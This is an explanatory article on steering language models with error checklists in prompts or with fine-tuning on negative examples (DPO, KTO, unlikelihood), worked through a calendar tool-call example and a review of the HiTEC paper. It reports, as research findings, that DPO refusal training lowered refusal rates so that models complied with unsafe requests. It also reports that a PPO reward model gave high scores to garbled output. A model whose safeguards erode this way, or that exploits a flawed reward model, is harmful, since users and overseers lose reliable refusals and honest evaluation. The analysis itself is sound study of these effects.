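# Error Checklists and Negative Examples: Steering Language Models by Prompt or by Fine-Tuning

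## What error checklists and negative examples are

An error checklist is a written list of mistakes that a language model tends to make. A negative example is an output that a developer shows a model, or uses in its training, as one to avoid. Developers use both to keep a model from repeating failures they have already seen, and can apply either through the prompt or through fine-tuning. Text in the prompt guides the model without changing its weights, which is called in-context guidance. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model should avoid the error without a reminder.

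### How a model comes to leave out a date

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a budget meeting with Dana on 14 May. The assistant is a language model connected to a calendar program. The model does not operate the calendar directly. It writes a tool call, a short structured text that other software reads and carries out. For this to work, a developer describes each tool to the model in advance. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for a library that trains language models, has such a description for a lamp: it gives the tool's name, its two parameters (the room and the state of the light), and a list that marks both as required. The calendar tool here requires a title, an attendee and a date. The model writes:

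```
{"name": "create_event",
 "arguments": {"title": "Budget meeting", "attendee": "Dana"}}
```

The user gave the date, but the call lacks it. The correct call adds `"date": "14 May"` after "Dana".

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the probabilities add up to one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

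The calendar error happens at one such step. After "Dana" the model can write a comma and continue to the date, or write a closing brace and end the call. Suppose the brace has a logit of 2, the comma has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The brace then gets 73% and the comma 27%, so the model usually omits the date. Correcting the error requires raising the comma's logit relative to the brace's.

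The logits depend on the prompt and the weights. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, including standing instructions, tool descriptions, examples and the user's request. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model uses to compute logits from a given text. Pretraining sets them by training the model to predict the next token across very large collections of text. Changing the weights affects every request, while adding a line to the prompt affects only requests that include it.

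Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good outputs and adjust the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. SFT on correct calendar calls therefore uses no negative examples. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged. Developers can train an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually of a type called LoRA, while the rest of the model stays frozen. They can later remove the adapter or scale its influence. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained two adapters for the same base model, one on right answers to multiple-choice questions and the other on wrong answers, so that they could vary the two influences separately.

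### One error, five uses

The shortest way to use the calendar error is to add a line to a checklist, such as "Do not leave out required parameters." The mistake is frequent enough that *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes "Missing Required Parameter" among its eight general errors. Negative instructions like this one are common in working software. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, extracted 57,640 prompts from public code on GitHub and found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them, though such instructions made up only 7% of all instructions. A typical one is "don't make the answers too long". The sample covers only Python files that use one of two popular programming interfaces. A language model did the labelling and sometimes marked ordinary restrictions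 as negative instructions, so the true share may be a little lower. Some negative instructions also define the task rather than record a known mistake, like the instruction to leave a text in Indonesian and not translate it.

A developer can instead put a worked bad example in the prompt, consisting of a booking request, the call without the date, and a label that marks the call as wrong. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) paired good and bad answers to the same question under labels such as "preferred answer" and "less preferred answer". The bad answers came from low-rated replies on web forums, the model's own unguided output, or an automatic check. They note that a "negative" answer need not be incorrect, only less preferred for a given audience. The call without a date is wrong for any audience, and a method that shifts tone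 may not fix omissions.

The remaining uses are forms of fine-tuning. The records below follow the formats in Hugging Face's documentation, with capitalized placeholders instead of the full text.

```
Preference pair:    {"prompt": REQUEST,
                     "chosen": CALL WITH DATE,
                     "rejected": CALL WITHOUT DATE}

Single bad output:  {"prompt": REQUEST,
                     "completion": CALL WITHOUT DATE,
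                     "label": False}

Text with warning:  {"text": "REQUEST. The following call is wrong,
                     because it lacks the required date:
                     CALL WITHOUT DATE"}
```

A preference pair holds a good and a bad output for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs to make the good output more likely relative to the bad one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on outputs individually marked good or bad, so a developer can use it when a prompt has only a bad output, or when the good and bad outputs come from different prompts.

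Ordinary training text has no separate label for good or bad examples, so the warning has to be part of the text. Training then makes every token in the record more probable given the tokens before it, including the tokens of the faulty call. Ideally, the model learns to write the faulty call only after a warning. DPO can start from the same logged mistake, but it makes the faulty call less probable relative to the correct one.

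### Naming, showing and correcting

Suppose a model makes a tool call that includes a title but omits the required date. The instruction "Do not leave out required parameters" names the error, and the faulty call shows it. The instruction "Copy the date from the request into the date field" gives the correction, as does the complete call. People often treat these four as interchangeable, but they give the model different information. Naming the error does not specify which parameter is missing or where its value should come from. The faulty call without an explanation does not identify what is wrong, which could be the title rather than the missing date.

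Guides for prompt writers tend to favour stating the correction. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) contrasts "Do not make the answer verbose", which names a failure without saying what to write instead, with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each. It reserves negative instructions for hard limits, such as a ban on invented citations. This is advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the calendar case well enough, since an instruction about the date field is more likely to help the model than a general warning to be careful.

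Some older evidence suggests that naming errors and showing them have different effects. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) gathered instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers on 61 language tasks and sorted them into fields. "Things to avoid" names errors, "negative examples" shows them, "reason" explains what is wrong with an example, and "suggestion" explains how to repair it. They fine-tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers.

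Mishra and colleagues found that adding "things to avoid" to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's average score from 20 to 25. Most of the gain came from tasks that called for small edits to a text, where the score rose from 34 to 58. Negative examples lowered scores. Removing them from the full instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35, and raised the score of GPT-3, which they prompted without fine-tuning, from 24 to 44. The tests of warnings and of negative examples started from different baselines, and both models are far weaker than current ones, so these results don't show which form works better now. They are still a good reason not to assume that a bad example has the same effect as a warning.

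A model can turn negative examples into written instructions, or a checklist into negative examples. In one variant of their method, Gao and Das had the model summarise how the good answers differed from the bad ones, then used only the summary as an instruction. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model turn a wrong answer into a rule of fewer than 32 words that begins with "Avoid" or "Do not" and is general enough to apply to similar problems. Cui and colleagues had a model insert errors from their checklist into correct calls, which produced negative examples for training.

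The distinction also complicates comparisons of prompting with training. A preference pair contains the correct call, while a checklist line usually does not. If DPO on pairs beats a checklist in the prompt, the advantage may come from updating the weights or simply from including the correct call in the data. A fair test would give both methods the same content.

### Winston's near miss

The calendar call is almost right, and the idea that almost-right examples are the most instructive is older than language models. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston studied how a program could learn concepts from examples. His best-known case is an arch built from toy blocks.

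Minsky and Papert (1971) describe the lesson in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The program receives an arch and stores a description of it as two upright blocks supporting a third. The teacher then shows it a similar scene in which the uprights touch, and tells it that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that contact is the difference, and adds a "rejection pointer" that rules contact out. In the third scene, the uprights no longer support the top block. This is not an arch either, and the program adds an "enforcement pointer" that makes support compulsory. The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top, which leads the program to accept a wider class of top blocks.

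In a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston called the two failed arches near misses and wrote their lessons as "must support" and "must not touch". Each near miss differs from the model arch in only one respect, so the program can attribute the failure to that difference and learn a definite lesson. The call without a date is like the scene without support because both lack something required. A call with an extra parameter would be like the scene in which the uprights touch.

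The parallel is limited because Winston's program compared two explicit descriptions and edited a rule, while fine-tuning makes small changes to a great many weights, with no guarantee that the model learns the one difference the developer had in mind. Minsky and Papert had already drawn this contrast between a "numerical" theory, in which each trial slightly strengthens wanted behaviour and weakens unwanted behaviour, and a "symbolic" theory, in which each trial changes the structure of the learner's program. They preferred the symbolic theory. Training by DPO or KTO is much closer to the numerical one.

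The term "near miss" has also broadened. Hamdan and Yuret, who credit the idea to Winston, use it for a wrong answer that is plausible. In one example, the question is which substance is a compound, the correct answer is table salt, and the near miss is "salt water". They compare it with an irrelevant answer from another science question ("reduce the energy requirements") and an unrelated one from a different test ("is playing the piano"). Plausibility and closeness in wording often go together, but not always. A call with the date 15 May differs from the correct call by one digit and looks plausible, while a call with the date "banana" is about as close in wording but is clearly wrong.

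### What a comparison has to measure

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning depends on four questions. The most obvious is how much the error falls. In the calendar example, a tester would run the same model on the same requests before and after the change and count the calls without a date. The tester would also have to count other errors, because a model that has stopped omitting dates might start inventing them for users who gave none.

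A checklist takes almost no work to add to a prompt, but the model has to process its tokens with every request. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start. Developers need examples and computing time, have to test the changed model, and may have to repeat the process when they move to a new base model.

A correction is also more useful if it carries over to cases unlike those that taught it. A model that has learned to include the date in calendar calls may still omit the recipient when it calls an email tool. A general instruction about required parameters at least mentions the wider class of errors. If the model is instead trained on a hundred preference pairs only about calendars, testers have to check whether it generalises to other tools.

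Finally, someone must write the list and maintain it. Mishra and colleagues estimate that preparing the instructions and data for a single task takes roughly 5 to 34 hours. Some of the instructions they collected had no negative examples, so they added their own. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends partly on how complete their hand-made list of error types is, and that it may miss errors nobody foresaw. Lists and training examples also go out of date. If the calendar's developers make the start time compulsory, "Do not leave out required parameters" still holds, but every "good" call in the old preference pairs now lacks a required parameter, and further training on those pairs would teach the model the error they were meant to remove.

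## Why a bad example acts differently in a prompt and in training

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model turns text into next-token probabilities in two stages. A neural network first turns the text so far, $x$, into a hidden embedding $h_x$, which is a long list of numbers. A matrix $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the embedding into logits. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of its row $W_v$ with $h_x$, which the model computes by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

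### What each route changes

A line in the prompt changes $x$ and therefore $h_x$, but not the network's weights or $W$. If a developer adds "Do not leave out required parameters" to the calendar assistant's prompt, the embedding after "Dana" changes, and the comma may become more likely than the closing brace. If the developer deletes the line, the embedding returns to exactly what it was.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training examples, and compute its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. Each training step then moves the weights a little way downhill:

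$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, including any adapter weights that are loaded, so a training step meant for calendar calls can change other answers too.

Because a model uses the same weights to predict every token, an update meant for one token can have large side effects on others. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training in which a student model writes text and a teacher model grades each token. When an update covered a single token position, that token's log-probability almost always moved in the direction indicated by the grade. In ordinary training, where each update covers many positions, it moved in that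 direction only about half the time, because updates meant for other positions cancelled or reversed the change. In one batch, a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 selected positions had on one another. Updates from a small set of near-identical calendar errors would probably conflict less, but through the same mechanism.

The prompt has a different weakness: a prohibition has to name what it forbids. If "Do not invite Dana" and "Do not invite Lee" led to the same hidden embedding just before the attendee's name, they would lead to the same logits, and the model could not follow both instructions. So when the prompt bans Dana, the embedding must contain some information about Dana.

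The trace could lower Dana's logit, as the developer intends, or raise it, since language models tend to repeat what is already in the text. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that a small model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word in human text. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger, though prohibitions do fail in some of the experiments described later. Training against a bad output avoids this particular risk, because the prompt no longer has to mention the error.

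### Three losses for bad outputs

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. It works on one token position at a time:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr) - \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $x_t$ is the correct next token, and $C$ is the set of tokens to avoid at that position. $p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $c$ after that text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on avoiding the tokens in $C$. The last term is the ordinary SFT loss.

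In the calendar example, the brace is the token to avoid, with a probability of 0.73, and the comma is the right token, with 0.27. The SFT term raises the comma's logit and lowers the brace's, each by 0.73 times the learning rate. With $\alpha = 1$, the unlikelihood term adds exactly the same changes, because when only two tokens have any real probability, suppressing one is equivalent to promoting the other.

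DPO works on whole outputs in pairs. To measure how far training has moved an output $y$, it uses the log-ratio $r(y) = \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole output under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before DPO began. The log-ratio starts at zero and becomes negative if training makes the output less likely. In this notation, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define is

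$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $y_w$ is the good output and $y_l$ the bad one (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs in the data. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.598 whether the good output has gained 1 and the bad one has lost 1, or the good output has lost 4 and the bad one has lost 6.

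The gradient shows the same indifference:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\bigl(\beta r(y_l) - \beta r(y_w)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

The $\sigma$ factor starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect on DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate. The factor multiplies both parts of the difference, so the upward push on the good output and the downward push on the bad one always have equal weight.

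KTO scores each output separately. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\bigl(\beta(r(y) - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r(y))\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") outputs, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that fits the example. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the model's own outputs. It measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. Sampling those outputs is slow, so KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching prompts with outputs that belong to other prompts in the same batch, and treats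 the estimate as a constant during training.

An output changes the weights most when $r(y)$ is close to $z_0$, and its effect shrinks as $r(y)$ moves away in either direction. Once a bad output has become very unlikely, KTO does little to lower its probability further. Examples that the model gets badly wrong also have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when labels are noisy, but think it may cause underfitting.

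### Where the removed probability goes

All three losses can make a bad output less likely, but this makes other outputs more likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the most likely one is an error. Lowering its logit by 2 multiplies its unnormalized probability by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. After rescaling to sum to one, the probabilities are about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The second token's probability has roughly doubled, whether that token is the right answer or a different mistake.

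A real training step also changes the other logits. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, a step of size 1 against a token lowers its logit by one minus its probability and raises each other token's logit by that other token's probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer effect, since the tokens that were already likely get the largest boosts. The table applies the formula to the same three tokens.

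| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Logit of A lowered by 2, others fixed | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| One gradient step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One gradient step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

In the last row, a step against C, which was already unlikely, surprisingly makes B less likely too, and A gains all the probability that B and C lose. If B is the correct token, the step has made the model worse. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why long DPO runs can make even the desired outputs less likely.

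Squeezing comes from the way a softmax normalises probabilities, so it isn't specific to language models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in multiclass logistic regression. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that it gets worse as the punished output becomes less likely. Mistakes that the model hardly ever makes are therefore poor targets for negative training, which is a problem for anyone who writes an error checklist by imagining mistakes and then trains against invented examples of them. An unnecessary line in a prompt, by contrast, mainly uses up some tokens and attention.

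There is some evidence of the same pattern in practice. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) tracked the probabilities of tokens in good outputs as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on good and bad reasoning. Tokens that started out likely tended to gain probability or lose only a little, while initially unlikely tokens tended to fall further, even though training was meant to favour the outputs containing them.

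Negative training can still help when the model already has several good continuations, because taking probability from a bad one raises the probability of all the good ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens share nearly all the probability, most of what one loses goes to the others in that group. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models only on their own wrong answers to mathematics problems, and both improved. One of them, Qwen3-4B, reached 94.0% on a standard test, close to the 94.5% it scores when allowed to reason at length before answering, so the training evidently uncovered an ability the model already had.

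Suppressing an error helps much less when the correct answer is unlikely. If the correct token has a probability of 0.001 and the error has 0.6, lowering the error's logit by 2 raises the correct token's probability to only about 0.002. A positive instruction such as "Copy the date from the request into the date field" has an advantage here because it specifies what to write. SFT on the correct call has the same advantage.

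These results describe single updates, but a training run consists of many. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the results hold over a full run. They collected answers from a fully trained model, then measured whether the gradient from bad outputs at earlier checkpoints pointed towards those answers. When they trained only on bad outputs, it did so throughout. In DPO, for prompts like those in the training data, the good outputs mainly determined the direction of training, and the bad ones had no clear effect on it. For a related but different set of prompts, the gradient from bad outputs pointed away from the final answers at first and towards them later.

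So the three-token example is a reliable guide to training on bad outputs alone, but a weaker one to a full DPO run. The later finding also leaves open the possibility that bad outputs help a correction carry over to new kinds of prompt, though Wang and colleagues measured gradient directions there, not whether the answers were better.

### How a near miss can drag down the good output

DPO has a further problem with pairs that are almost identical. For example, the correct calendar call might have the date 14 May and the near miss 15 May. Assume for simplicity that each number is one token. The two outputs are the same before the number, so the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel there. At the number itself, DPO raises the logit of "14" and lowers that of "15" by the same amount, which is what the developer wants.

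The trouble comes afterwards. Both outputs continue with "May", but one follows "14" and the other "15". Suppose "May" has a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.8 after the wrong one. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit up by $1 - p$, so the good output pushes "May" up by 0.1. The bad output pushes it down by 0.2. If the two contexts are so similar that both pushes act on the same logit, the net change is

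$$(1 - 0.9) - (1 - 0.8) = -0.1$$

times the size of the step. The other tokens' logits rise by 0.1 in total, so "May" becomes less likely in the good output, although it was correct. The same happens at every later token that is more probable after the right number than after the wrong one. If those losses outweigh the gain at "14", the good output as a whole becomes less likely, and the DPO loss can still fall because the bad output has dropped further.

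The effect on the good output depends on how much the two contexts overlap. Let $\kappa$ be the inner product of their hidden embeddings, scaled so that it is 1 when the embeddings are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. Counting only the changes to $W$, the logit of "May" in the good output changes by $0.1 - 0.2\kappa$, so it falls when $\kappa$ is above one half. For contexts that differ by one digit, $\kappa$ will usually be well above that. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this more generally as gradient entanglement, in which the probabilities of the good and bad outputs rise or fall together when their gradients overlap too much.

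Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, analysed this failure for pairs that differ in a single token, and attributed it to the small number of edits between the outputs. Razin and colleagues named the broader phenomenon likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the good outputs even though training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also appears on test data.

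Displacement can occur even when the two responses share no tokens after the point where they differ. Razin and colleagues trained three models, each on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They explain that DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which raises the probability of any token whose row in $W$ points that way. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, so what remains may favour "Yes" as much as "No".

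The same thing happened at a larger scale when they used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models learned to comply with requests they used to refuse, even though compliance was never the preferred answer when a refusal was available.

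To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the good output, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the bad output. The angle brackets denote the inner product, and $\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from general preference data, and the ranking by CHES score matched the severity of displacement exactly. The number of edits between the outputs, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict it. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals.

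This result rules out edit distance as a general warning sign, but it comes from chat answers, which are very different from two tool calls that differ in one digit. The shared-token argument applies most directly to near misses like these. When Cui and colleagues trained with DPO on such near misses, the log-probabilities of both the good and the bad calls fell.

They also argue, less convincingly, that near misses make the DPO gradient vanish because the two outputs have similar probabilities. At the token where the outputs differ, DPO pushes the two logits in opposite directions by the same amount, however probable either token is. The small gradients that Cui and colleagues measured could equally mean that DPO had already separated the pairs.

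### Does KTO avoid the problem?

Cui and colleagues chose KTO for their own method, HiTEC, partly because they expected it to escape displacement. Their argument starts from the KTO gradient for a good and a bad output:

$$\nabla L_{\text{KTO}} = -a_w \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + a_l \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Unlike in DPO, the weights $a_w$ and $a_l$ can differ. Cui and colleagues state that if $a_w > a_l$, training raises the logit of the correct token. The calendar example shows that this condition isn't enough. With the two weights included, the push on "May" is

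$$a_w(1 - 0.9) - a_l(1 - 0.8) = 0.1\,a_w - 0.2\,a_l$$

which is positive only if $a_w$ is more than twice $a_l$. With $a_w = 1.5$ and $a_l = 1$, their condition holds and the logit still falls, by 0.05 times the step size. In general, if a shared token has probability $p_w$ after the right token and $p_l$ after the wrong one, the ratio $a_w/a_l$ has to exceed $(1 - p_l)/(1 - p_w)$.

| Probability after the right token | Probability after the wrong token | Ratio $a_w/a_l$ must exceed |
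|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Their condition is sufficient only when the shared token is no more likely after the right token than after the wrong one, as in the last row. In that case DPO would not have lowered the shared token's logit either.

The actual weights depend on the KTO settings, and Cui and colleagues' formula for them contains a slip. Differentiating the loss gives $a_w = \lambda_D\,\sigma(c_w)\bigl(1 - \sigma(c_w)\bigr)$, with $c_w = \beta(r(y_w) - z_0)$, and $a_l$ has the same form with $\lambda_U$ and $r(y_l)$ in place of $\lambda_D$ and $r(y_w)$. Both weights also contain a factor $\beta$, which cancels in the ratio. When training starts, all the log-ratios are zero, so $a_w/a_l$ equals $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$. Both $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ default to 1, which does not meet even the condition that Cui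 and colleagues state, and they don't report which values they used.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5, still below 2, when the data contain as many good outputs as bad ones. Going higher may hurt performance. When they trained a model on general preference data, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 2 lowered its score on a school mathematics test from 53.5 to 43.0.

Early in training, KTO with equal weights behaves much like DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, a pair in which the good output has gained 1 and the bad one has lost 1 has a combined KTO loss of 0.950. If they have lost 4 and 6 instead, the loss is 0.953. The loss is therefore almost the same whether the developer gets the intended outcome or both outputs become less likely.

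The difference appears later in training, because the pull of each output fades separately. As the bad output becomes less likely, $a_l$ shrinks, and the ratio can pass 2 even with equal $\lambda$ values. If the good output's probability and $z_0$ haven't changed, the bad output must first become about 45 million times less likely than under the reference model, or about 59,000 times with $\lambda_D/\lambda_U = 1.5$. These factors are less extreme than they sound, because they apply to a whole output, which may be hundreds of tokens long. KTO may well do less damage than DPO over a full run.

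So KTO can limit displacement, but its loss doesn't guarantee this. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the log-ratios of good and bad outputs both decline when the learning rate is too high, and Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work. Cui and colleagues got better tool calls with KTO, but their result doesn't show that the argument from $a_w > a_l$ explains the improvement.

A more direct remedy is to add an SFT term for the good output to the DPO loss. In the calendar example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO gradient starts with a weight of 0.05 on each output, so an SFT term with any weight above 0.05 reverses the downward push on "May". Razin and colleagues found that such a term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusal rates further. Another option is to train only on the token where the two outputs diverge and leave the shared tokens after it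 out of the loss. Final-token preference optimisation (FTPO), covered later, does roughly this.

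## A tool-calling experiment that tried both methods

Cui and colleagues wrote one set of error lists and used it for both prompting and fine-tuning. Their method is called HiTEC (Hierarchical Tool Error Checklist). In the prompting version, the model reads the lists. In the training version, another model uses the lists to write faulty tool calls, and KTO trains the first model to avoid them. The team ran both versions on the same Llama models and test questions.

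Many methods for teaching tool use let a model call real tools and learn from the failures. Cui and colleagues object that these calls cost money (they cite $10 to $25 per 1,000 requests for a web search service) and that the tools are sometimes unstable. They argue that most failures are of a few common kinds, so a developer can write them down in advance without calling any tools.

### Eight general errors and a list for each tool

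The general list has eight errors, which the researchers chose based on earlier experience with models and tools. The examples below illustrate these errors with the calendar assistant.

| No. | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong tool name | The model calls the email tool to book a meeting |
| 1 | Missing required parameter | The call has no date |
| 2 | Invalid parameter type | The attendee is the number 7 |
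| 3 | Empty parameter value | The date is an empty string |
| 4 | Redundant parameter | The call sets a location that the user never mentioned |
| 5 | Invalid output format | The call has "Name" where the software expects "name" |
| 6 | Redundant information | The model adds "Here is the call you need" |
| 7 | Wrong number of tools | The model books the meeting twice |

Each tool also has its own list, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, wrote from the tool's description and a template. For each error, the list contains a sample request, a faulty call, an error message and a "thought" about the correction. An entry for the calendar tool might show a call without a date, the message "The 'date' parameter is required" and advice to include every required parameter. The general list mostly names errors, while the tool-specific lists also show them and explain how to fix them.

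So people wrote only the general list and the template. The template covers six of the eight errors and leaves out wrong tool names and wrong numbers of tools, which matters for the training results below.

### Two rounds of prompting

In the prompting version, the user's first message includes the general list, and the model writes a call. In a second round, the model receives the tool-specific list and can correct the call.

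This design gives the model a second attempt as well as a list. Cui and colleagues compare it with a single attempt, a single attempt after step-by-step reasoning, and the general list alone, but not with a second attempt without a list, so some of the benefit of the tool-specific lists could come from the chance to check the call again.

### Faulty calls for training

For the training version, Cui and colleagues took requests and correct calls from the public dataset xlam-function-calling-60k and prompted a model to introduce one error from the checklist into each call. The prompt forbids invented parameter names, so a redundant parameter has to be one that the tool accepts.

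The results are often nearly correct. In one example, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and for the four largest numbers in a list. The correct answer passes the corner coordinates to an area tool, and the list with `"n": 4` to a second tool. The faulty answer is identical except that it also passes `"n": 4` to the area tool.

They labelled the original calls "True" and the altered ones "False" and ran KTO on 12,000 samples. They trained all the weights of the smaller models, but only LoRA adapters for the two 70-billion-parameter models. The number of samples is a little puzzling, because they describe making one faulty call for every request, which would give about 120,000 samples if the dataset has the 60,000 requests in its name. Either they used a tenth of the data or one of the figures is wrong.

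It is also unclear how the tool-specific lists were used. According to the main text, the model works from the list for the tool in question, but the prompt in the appendix contains only the generic template.

Cui and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on the same data. PPO first trains a reward model to score outputs, then trains the language model to earn high scores. The results were poor. On one benchmark, Tool-Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 57.12 before training, 59.19 after KTO and 4.37 after PPO. The reward model had been accurate on its own test data, yet it gave a high score to an output with formatting errors and a long piece of unrelated code. The bad examples it was trained on were correct calls with small edits, so it had presumably learned little about output that was bad in other ways.

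Cui and colleagues give no benchmark scores for DPO, so their results don't show how much better KTO would be in use.

### What the scores count

The tests use five sets of requests from four public benchmarks: two levels of API-Bank, plus Tool-Alpaca, Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven. The training examples came from a different dataset, so the training version has to work on other collections of tools. Each set has between 114 and 399 requests, and only Tool-Alpaca has requests that need several tools.

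Cui and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two proportions. Precision $P$ is the share of the items in the model's output that are correct. Recall $R$ is the share of the items in the reference answer that the model produced. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

usually multiplied by 100. One version counts only tool names, and the other counts names and parameters together.

The paper doesn't define what counts as an item, but the combined score clearly gives credit for partly correct calls. On Nexus Raven, untreated Llama3-8B scored 14.83 for names and 17.44 for names and parameters together. The combined score couldn't be higher than the name score if it required the whole call to be right.

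Suppose the tool name and each parameter count as one item. The calendar call without a date then contains three of the reference answer's four items and no incorrect ones. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 86, although the calendar program would reject it. A call with the wrong date scores 75, but it might go through and put the meeting on the wrong day. We therefore can't tell from a gain of a few F1 points how many more calls would have worked.

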